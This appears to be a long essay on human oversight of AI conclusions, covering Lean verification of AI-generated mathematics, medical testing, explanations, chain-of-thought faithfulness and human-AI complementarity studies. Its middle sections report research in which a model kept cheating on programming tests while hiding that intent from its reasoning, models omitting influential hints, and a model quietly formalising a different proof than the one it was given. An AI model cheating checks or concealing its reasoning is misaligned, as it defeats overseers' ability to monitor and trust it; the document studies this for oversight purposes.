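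OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that broke its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A sign error is the kind of mistake that stops a proof from passing in Lean.

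Independent review since then has been slow and partial. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT says he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the more than half that nobody has verified in Lean. Some may be impossible to review in the ordinary way. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

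Readers can also miss a lot of mistakes when the prose is clear. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an AI checker found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal review had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision.

A Lean file also can't serve as a certificate until someone runs it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 groups of results from the October release and labelled 19 as having a formal version of the headline result. Those labels record which files were in the repository, not whether anyone had compiled them and seen the proofs pass.

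### What Lean leaves to the reader

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formal claim about the difference between two quantities can therefore be true in Lean but false as a mathematician would read it.

Even careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a team that translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven, the audits found that the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by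 October 2026.

A formal statement can also match the written claim and still not answer the question people cared about. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of a million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, points out that the official problem description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties, and argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Five physicists had agreed to assess the 1,147-page manuscript. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, by the same critic, says their published assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If the critic is right, the code could pass that check without bringing anyone much closer to the prize.

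The written proof may be a different argument from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof of this fact based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a version in Lean. The false factorisation gives −1 at $x = 0$, where $p(x)$ is actually 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof built on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have concluded that the written one was sound.

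Bastounis and his co-authors found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

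A checker who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper, provided that the formal statement is right. But anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step, because Lean may never have checked it. A Lean check also doesn't show who deserves credit for the ideas. Scientific American reports that experts have complained that two of the August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

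Certificates also take work to produce. According to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, finding the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still calls the problem only "apparently" solved pending review. Even so, experts reviewing a Lean proof can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which is far less work than re-deriving a proof of more than a hundred pages.

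The larger limitation is that most conclusions outside mathematics and computing have no formal statement to prove. Lean could verify that software correctly computes a probability of haemorrhage from the pixels of a scan, but it could not verify that the patient is bleeding, which requires evidence from the patient.

### Testing the conclusion against the world

An independent test checks the same fact using different evidence. Suppose an AI tool flags the mammograms of 100 women, 30 of whom have cancer. Surgeons who acted on the flags alone would operate on 70 women without cancer. In a needle biopsy, a doctor takes a small sample from the suspicious spot and a pathologist examines the cells. The pathologist can tell whether the sample contains cancer without knowing how the tool works or what data its developers used.

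The test has to be independent, meaning that its mistakes have different causes from the tool's. A biopsy needle can miss the tumour and a pathologist can misjudge the cells, but a misleading pattern the tool learned from old mammograms doesn't make either mistake more likely. A second AI model trained on the same mammograms could easily have learned the same pattern, so its agreement would be much weaker evidence.

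Some tests can also check an all-clear. When a CT scan of a patient with a sudden headache looks normal but the doctor still suspects bleeding around the brain, she can perform a lumbar puncture, drawing fluid from the lower back for a laboratory to test for blood or its breakdown products. But the procedure hurts, the needle can cause bleeding that confuses the result, and the breakdown products take hours to form. The test also misses some kinds of bleed inside the skull. A hospital would not do this for every clear scan, so a tool's missed bleeds are harder to catch with a follow-up test than its false alarms.

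In protein research, checking an answer can take much longer than finding it, which is the reverse of the usual situation. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, often within minutes. To check the prediction by crystallography, researchers must produce the protein, crystallize it and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals.

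An experimental measurement is still worth making when a lot depends on the details. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with crystallographic data. Many matched remarkably closely, but some differed substantially from the data even where AlphaFold had assigned very high confidence. A laboratory cannot measure every structure it predicts, so it has to choose which ones to check. For a drug company about to spend years developing a molecule that must fit one pocket of one protein, measuring that protein may add little to the cost of the project.

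A test can protect the people affected by a decision only if the result arrives before the decision takes effect. A surgeon can usually postpone a cancer operation until the biopsy comes back. When doctors suspect a stroke, they have only a few hours to give a clot-dissolving drug, and brain tissue dies while they wait. Giving the drug immediately is also dangerous, because it can kill a patient whose symptoms come from a bleed. Investigators may establish that the target of an air strike was a family home, but only after the strike has killed the family.

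### Three kinds of explanation

If no certificate exists and a test would take too long, an overseer may still ask the machine for its reasons. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines explaining something as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of it. Feeling that one understands is not enough. AI developers call at least three quite different things explanations, and each can produce that feeling without justified understanding.

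**Highlighted image regions.** The radiologist receives the scan with a coloured patch over the pixels that most affected the tool's output. If she looks there and recognises a bright area as blood, she has confirmed the finding for herself. But the patch doesn't show why those pixels affected the output. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a highlighted region on a chest X-ray that contains both useful and useless features, so the doctor cannot tell which of them mattered. An all-clear is even harder to check this way, because no single region can show that there is no bleed.

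Some highlighting methods also describe the model poorly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same pictures, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the image. Those pictures would look convincing whatever the network had learned.

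**Simpler models that approximate the system.** Software can change the details of a case slightly, record how the system's output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. The overseer receives a short list of factors and their weights, such as "age: +0.2", and learns roughly how the system behaves on similar cases. However, the formula may be inaccurate for this case, and she can't easily tell whether it is. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects that a formula that matches the system on 90% of cases gives the wrong account of it in the other 10%.

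Approximations can still expose a fault that affects many cases. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each image drove the prediction, only three did. This helps someone over the loop decide whether to use the system at all, but it is less help to an overseer checking whether a particular prediction is correct.

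Language models such as GPT-6 Astra can write out a chain of reasoning steps before or along with an answer, and an overseer can read the steps to look for a false claim or an inference that does not follow. If she can verify every step herself, it does not matter whether the model used those steps to reach its answer, just as a valid Lean proof establishes a theorem even when the accompanying paper argues differently. Diagnoses can rarely be checked this way. For example, "The pattern favours pneumonia over heart failure" is a judgment about how to weigh evidence, and the overseer can neither confirm it step by step nor be sure that the model based its diagnosis on it.

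### Why stated reasoning can be unreliable

A language model writes out its reasoning as text, but the text does not record the billions of internal calculations that produce it. Training usually rewards correct or well-received answers and does not directly reward an accurate account of those calculations. Developers also have no complete description of the calculations in words to check the account against. The written reasons may therefore leave out a factor that changed the answer.

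Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and an honest account would have said so. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiment still shows how plausible medical reasoning could omit that a referral letter had suggested the diagnosis.

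Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on the tests. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but the intention no longer appeared in its reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so the most capable models do not necessarily produce the written reasoning that is most useful to an overseer.

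### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people work with an AI system about as accurate as they are. Participants either answered questions from a law school admission test or judged whether reviews were positive. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone. Adding explanations of the system's answers did not increase this gain, but it made people more likely to accept those answers, whether they were right or wrong.

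An explanation can therefore raise accuracy while weakening oversight. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. Without explanations, overseers accept 90% of its right answers and reject half of its wrong ones, so they make 810 + 50 = 860 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers but reject only 30% of the wrong ones, so they make 855 + 30 = 885 correct decisions. That is 25 more than before, but they now miss 70 of the machine's 100 errors instead of 50.

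Medical evidence from before the current language models was not encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The loss was 9.1 points when the predictions came with highlighted X-ray regions, but the difference between the two losses could have been due to chance.

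More recent experiments with language models suggest that an explanation's content matters. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, but they relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

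The best result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases from radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI help, and by 7.2% compared with a bare diagnosis from the model. It also helped more than a list of alternative diagnoses. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. That is plausible, since radiologists can compare each step with the image, but the gain could also have come from radiologists accepting more of the model's correct answers.

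The helpful explanations probably differ from the others in how easy they are to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI system's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. A path drawn through a difficult maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which makes it close to a certificate. A citation to a page works similarly, while a fluent paragraph of reasons may take as long to check as the original question takes to answer.

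The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists the idea that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight as a flawed assumption. It still recommends that decisions be explainable, which is reasonable if the explanation gives the overseer something to check.

### Which conclusions have a cheap check

The same machine can produce conclusions that are easy to check and others that are nearly impossible, so sorting conclusions by task is more useful than sorting them by system.

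| Conclusion | How to check it | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is 83 × 97 | Multiply | Seconds |
| A theorem with a Lean proof is true | Run Lean and read the formal statement | Computing time and some expert reading |
| There is a bleed at this spot on the scan | Look at the spot | Usually minutes |
| This lump is cancer | Biopsy | Days |
| This protein has a certain shape | Laboratory measurement | Often months |
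| This summary leaves out nothing important | Read the whole file | As much work as the summary was meant to save |
| This defendant will miss court if released | Release her and wait | Weeks or months, and no answer if she stays in jail |

The police summary that Relins and Birks worry about is only partly easy to check. If every sentence in it cites a page of the file, an officer can quickly confirm what the summary contains. Confirming that it hasn't left out a witness takes her longer, and premise 3 is close to true for that claim.

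Forecasts about a single person are harder to check, because even the outcome may provide little evidence of whether the forecast was right. Suppose one tool gives a patient an 80% chance of dying within a year, another gives 60%, and a doctor initially thinks either tool is equally likely to be right. If the patient dies within the year, the doctor's confidence in the first tool should rise only from 50% to 57% under Bayes' rule (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57). If the medical team withdraws life support because of the forecast, the death is even weaker evidence, since the forecast helped to cause it.

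Redoing the calculation would not help the doctor much either, because she could reproduce the 80% exactly and still not know whether it was a good estimate for this patient. She has to rely mainly on the tool's track record for this kind of conclusion, so the argument against case-by-case checking is strongest here. That argument is weakest when a certificate exists, because the overseer can then confirm the answer however much more capable the machine is.

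Even when the AI makes a forecast, an overseer can check some of its inputs. If a judge finds that the file used to calculate a defendant's risk score contains another person's convictions, he has good reason to reject the score, although he does not know the correct one.

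## When a less accurate expert still improves the decision

According to premise 4, an overseer who cannot verify a conclusion adds nothing to the decision or does harm. The judge who rejects a risk score because of a mistake in the file seems to be a counterexample. Whether overseers like him help in general depends on how often they are right when they overrule the machine.

Suppose that the machine and the radiologist from the earlier example, who read 950 and 900 of 1,000 head scans correctly, disagree about 110 scans. The machine is right about 80 of these and the radiologist about 30. Of the remaining scans, both read 870 correctly and 20 incorrectly. A hospital that always follows the machine gets 950 correct readings, but it would get 980 if it could pick the right reader in every disagreement. So the radiologist could correct 30 of the machine's errors even though she is less accurate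 overall, but these corrections are mixed in with 80 disagreements in which she is wrong.

Suppose she overrules the machine in 40 of the 110 disagreements. The hospital gains a correct reading each time she is right and loses one each time she is wrong. If she is right in 25 of the 40, the hospital ends up with 950 + 25 − 15 = 960 correct readings. If she is right in only 15, it ends up with 940. She has to be right in more than 20 to improve on the machine's 950. If she chose the 40 at random, she would be right in about 11, and the total would fall to about 932.

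In general, overruling the machine helps if she is right more than half the time when she does it. She is right in only 27% of the disagreements, so she needs some sign of when to overrule. For example, she might notice that the patient moved during the scan. Suppose the patient moved in 20 of the 30 disagreements in which she is right and 10 of the 80 in which the machine is right. If she overrules the machine in those 30 cases and defers in the rest, the hospital gets 960 correct readings, even though she is still the less accurate reader and has not redone the machine's analysis.

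Paul Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas, gave the classic example of a sign that should override a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. But Meehl did not think this justified overruling formulas often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions seem to make too many, and that their wrong corrections seem to outnumber their right ones.

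The radiologist needs to be right in more than half of her overrides only if a missed bleed and a false alarm do equal harm. If a missed bleed does twenty times as much harm, she should overrule an all-clear whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. She could then be wrong in most of her overrides and still help patients. But if the developers set the machine's alarm threshold using the same ratio, an all-clear means the machine already estimated the chance at below 5%, and she needs evidence strong enough to raise it above that.

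### How much the expert's evidence can add

That evidence has to be something the machine has not already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how much an expert can add when she and a machine share some of their evidence. In the model, both estimate an unknown number, such as the volume of blood inside a patient's skull. Each has a *signal*, which equals the true number plus random error. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means smaller errors. The *prior* is what anyone would expect before seeing evidence about this patient, and it has its own precision.

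When sources are independent, their precisions add up, and the expected squared error of the best estimate is 1 divided by the total. Suppose the prior has precision 1, and the expert and the machine have independent signals with precisions 1 and 4. The expected squared error is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 for the expert alone and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 for the machine alone. Combining their signals optimally lowers it to 1/(1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 0.167. The expert can therefore reduce the machine's expected squared error by a sixth, even though she is much less accurate.

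*Information overlap* ($\lambda$) is the share of the machine's evidence that the expert already has. If the machine has four equally informative pieces of evidence and the expert's only piece is one of these, the overlap is 1/4. It is this low even though the machine has everything the expert has, because $\lambda$ is a share of the machine's evidence, not of the expert's.

Overlap determines the *incremental precision*, which is how much the machine's signal adds to what the expert already has. If $\tau_H$ is the precision of her signal and $\tau_A$ that of the machine's, the incremental precision is

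$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A - \lambda^2/\tau_H}.$$

With an overlap of 1/4, this is 0.5625/0.1875 = 3. The machine gives the expert three new pieces, so the total precision is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and the ideal combination has an expected squared error of 1/5 = 0.20. The machine achieves the same error alone, so even an expert who reasons perfectly adds nothing.

The model includes a common reasoning mistake called *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. For example, a doctor might receive a machine's diagnosis that already reflects a blood test, and then count the same test as further support for it.

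When the machine already has the expert's only piece of evidence, correlation neglect makes her count that piece twice. In her estimate, the prior has a weight of one, her own piece has two, and the machine's other three pieces have one each. The weights add up to six, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}{6^2} = \frac{8}{36} \approx 0.222.$$

This is far better than the 0.50 she would get alone but worse than the machine's 0.20. Premise 4 is true of her, since the hospital would get better estimates if it ignored her. It stops being true if she has enough evidence of her own:

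| Share of the expert's evidence that the machine already has | Ideal combination | Expert who assumes independence | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| Half | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| All | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

With these precisions, the expert who assumes independence neither improves nor worsens the estimate when the machine has 60% of her evidence. When the machine has less than that, she improves the estimate despite her mistaken assumption.

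An expert can do worse by giving her own opinion too much weight than by double counting. Suppose the machine has none of the expert's evidence, but she gives her own signal as much weight as the machine's, with the prior still at one sixth. Her expected squared error is about 0.245, higher than in any case in the table.

Independent evidence is especially valuable when a disease is rare and a doctor has to be fairly sure before treating it. Amin and colleagues give an example in which one person in 1,000 has the disease, and doctor and machine each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, each flags 700 who are sick and 9,990 who are healthy, so a flag from either one, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance that the patient is sick. If their evidence is independent, they both flag 490 of the sick and only about 100 of the healthy. A patient with two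 flags then has an 83% chance of being sick, which is high enough to justify a dangerous treatment that one flag could not.

### Whether a better machine makes the expert useless

Amin and colleagues also use the model to predict what happens as machines improve. They increase the machine's precision while keeping the overlap fixed, because they expect a machine that gathers more evidence from the same pool to pick up shared and unshared pieces in steady proportions. They assume that the expert always neglects correlation. If the prior and her signal both have precision 1, three patterns are possible:

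- **Overlap below 0.5.** Seeing the machine's estimate always makes the expert more accurate than she would be alone. At first the pair is also more accurate than the machine, but once the machine is precise enough, it does better without her. With an overlap of 0.45, this happens at a precision of about 1.5.
- **Overlap between 0.5 and 0.75.** A weak machine makes the expert less accurate, because most of what it offers is evidence she already has and will count twice. With an overlap of 0.67, the machine starts to help her at a precision of about 0.7 and does better without her from about 1.1.
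- **Overlap above 0.75.** The pair is never the best choice. A hospital should use the expert alone until the machine is more precise than she is, and the machine alone after that.

Since the machine alone eventually does best in every pattern, Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if machines improve and people do not get better at using them. This gives theoretical support to the prediction that AI alone will come to outperform doctors who use AI. But this result depends entirely on the expert's mistake in combining the signals. In the model, an expert who combines them ideally never makes the estimate worse, and she improves it whenever she has evidence the machine lacks.

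The conclusion also assumes that the overlap stays fixed as the machine improves, which cannot hold indefinitely, because the machine cannot share more evidence with the expert than she has. If she has one piece and the overlap is 0.45, a machine with a precision of about 2.2 already has that piece, and any further evidence it gathers must lower the overlap. The share of her evidence that the machine has is therefore a more useful measure. Rearranging the model's formulas shows that if this share never exceeds half, the pair always beats the machine alone, however precise the machine becomes and even though she double-counts the shared evidence. If the share exceeds half, the machine will eventually do better without her.

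An expert can still be useful when a machine is more accurate, because she may have evidence it lacks. Training the machine on ten times as many head scans does not give it what a doctor learns by talking to the patient. But if the hospital starts recording consultations and feeding them to the machine, the radiologist or emergency doctor may lose that advantage, even if the machine reads scans no better than before.

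Her contribution shrinks as the machine improves. If the machine's precision is 100 and it has none of her evidence, ideally combining the two signals reduces the expected squared error from 0.0099 to 0.0098, about 1%. A hospital might reasonably decide that this gain is not worth a doctor's time, particularly since a small mistake in weighing the signals would cancel it.

### What experiments have found

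Complementarity, where human and machine together do better than either alone, is possible in theory but has been uncommon in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two performed better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than the humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so people usually benefited from working with AI but did not usually improve the results of an AI that already outperformed them.

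The average combines two opposite results. When the humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment in the review produced both results with the same kind of participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

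Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but arithmetic explains part of the pattern. On yes-or-no questions, a human who is more accurate than the AI is right in most of their disagreements, so even randomly chosen overrides will usually be right. If the AI is more accurate, random overrides will usually be wrong, and she needs skill at choosing them.

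The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, as they do when overseeing a diagnosis, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to human and AI in advance, and they showed a small gain that could also have been due to chance.

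We can infer little about any particular hospital from these averages. Results varied greatly between experiments, many of the participants were students or online workers, and the AI systems predate current language models. The experiments also covered only tasks that humans and AI could each do alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. Software then chose between the two answers based on how confident the AI and the people were. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than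 the AI alone.

The potential gain was small because the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The software captured less than a twentieth of that gain because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

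Xu and colleagues also looked at 122 questions on which the AI was least confident. People answered 28.4% of these correctly alone, and 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. This was slightly better than the AI's 37.7%, but most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

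A second form of help split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer only those the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but it did not help with detecting deception. When GPT-5-mini was asked to break down a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively, it wrote subquestions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

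The study is weak evidence about experts, since none of the participants were chosen for their expertise. It was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points, and stronger models may make different mistakes. Still, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. An overseer who knows about such differences could tell when to give her own judgment more weight, even if the AI's stated confidence doesn't help her decide.

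*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the rule from the head-scan example. If the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always follows any answer they agree on, the pair beats the AI exactly when the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. The paper then applies its framework to seven medical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and made a final decision. The last column of the table shows how often clinicians were right when they kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

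| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
| Inflamed tissue in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
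| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

Clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in three of the seven tasks, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and most of the clinicians' overrides were wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage clinicians from correcting it.

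Their own counts point to a different problem. On the knee scans, radiologists gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times but kept a wrong answer against the AI's correct one 238 times. The other three tasks without complementarity show the same imbalance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when there is reason not to, therefore accounted for far fewer of these clinicians' errors than their reluctance to change their minds.

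The radiologists were also poor at choosing when to overrule the AI. They had been right in 44% of all their disagreements with it, and they were right in 46% of those where they kept their own answer, hardly better than choosing at random. On the other three tasks, the clinicians' choices beat random selection by six to nine percentage points. Those clinicians had some idea of when they were right, but they overruled the AI too often to benefit from it.

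The setting may have made this worse, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Five of the seven studies, including all four that found no complementarity, also used a simulated AI, whose errors may have been harder to anticipate than those of a real one. Both studies with real AI systems found complementarity, but their AI was less accurate than the clinicians, so they do not show that clinicians can improve on a more accurate AI.

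A hospital could settle whether its own staff improve the AI's decisions by recording every override and checking it once the true answer is known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, recommend roughly this approach, treating past complementarity as part of a human-AI team's track record. They also warn that complementarity doesn't measure the size or cost of the gain, and that an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients.

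The record of an expert's overrides has to be fairly long to show whether they help. A radiologist who was right in 24 of 40 overrides appears to be helping, but her long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Sorting the overrides by reason would be more informative. Those based on the patient's movement might be right 70% of the time and those based on a general impression 30%, in which case she should make only the first kind.

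### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do with her own reasons when she knows that another source is more reliable. *Deference* means adopting another source's judgment because that source is more reliable than oneself. According to the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski defends in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates a version of this view for machines to argue against it. On that version, a radiologist who recognises that the machine reads scans better than she does should believe its reading and give her own impression no weight.

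The main argument for preemption is that if a source has a better track record than you, you will be right most often by always believing it. Any compromise will sometimes lead you to reject its judgment, and you will usually be wrong when you do. *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, a chapter about distrust of experts, also supports preemption by criticising the ideal that people should think critically for themselves without restriction.

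For the radiologist, preemption guarantees 950 correct readings out of 1,000. Weighing her own reasons could give her as many as 980 or as few as 870, depending on which disagreements she resolves in her own favor. The track-record argument is therefore sound if she cannot pick those disagreements better than at random. It fails if she can identify a group of disagreements in which she is usually right, because she can be less reliable than the machine overall but more reliable in those cases.

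Lange raises three objections to preemption and thinks all of them are more serious for AI than for human authorities. First, even an excellent authority may not have considered everything that the person relying on it knows, and a machine's success may lead users to assume that it has. Second, people can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authority, and machines rarely show hesitation or other signs that something is wrong. Third, a person who discards her own reasons may receive none in return, because many AI systems give only an answer.

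Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the machine's output is one weighty reason among others. Users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the machine has been validated, such as a child's scan when all the tests were on adults.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same errors.
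- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this is closer to preemption than it sounds. A defender of preemption can accept the first two exceptions, since a machine outside its domain or with a known fault is not an authority on the question. The third leaves her with two authorities and no clear instruction about which to follow. The main disagreement is about the fourth, where the machine is reliable and within its domain but the radiologist has evidence that it lacks.

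Such evidence is not enough by itself to justify an override. Suppose the machine gives a 98% probability of a bleed, and the radiologist learns something about the patient that is twice as common in people without one. The probability falls only to about 96%, so she should still act on the machine's reading. Lange's wording allows for this, since reconsidering a judgment does not mean rejecting it. But an overseer who treated every piece of new evidence as a reason to overrule the machine would do a lot of damage.

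The model of information overlap shows when preemption and total evidence each give good advice. If the machine already has all the expert's evidence, weighing everything correctly leads to the machine's estimate, so the two views agree. If the expert has evidence of her own and can weigh it well, preemption wastes it. If the machine has most of her evidence and she tends to count it twice, following the preemption rule will make her more accurate, even though total evidence is the better ideal. A hospital writing rules for its staff has to consider how well they actually weigh evidence, and the knee-scan results suggest it should not be too optimistic.

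Another objection is that machines are the wrong kind of thing to defer to. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics, adds that AI alone can have only "weak authority in certain contexts".

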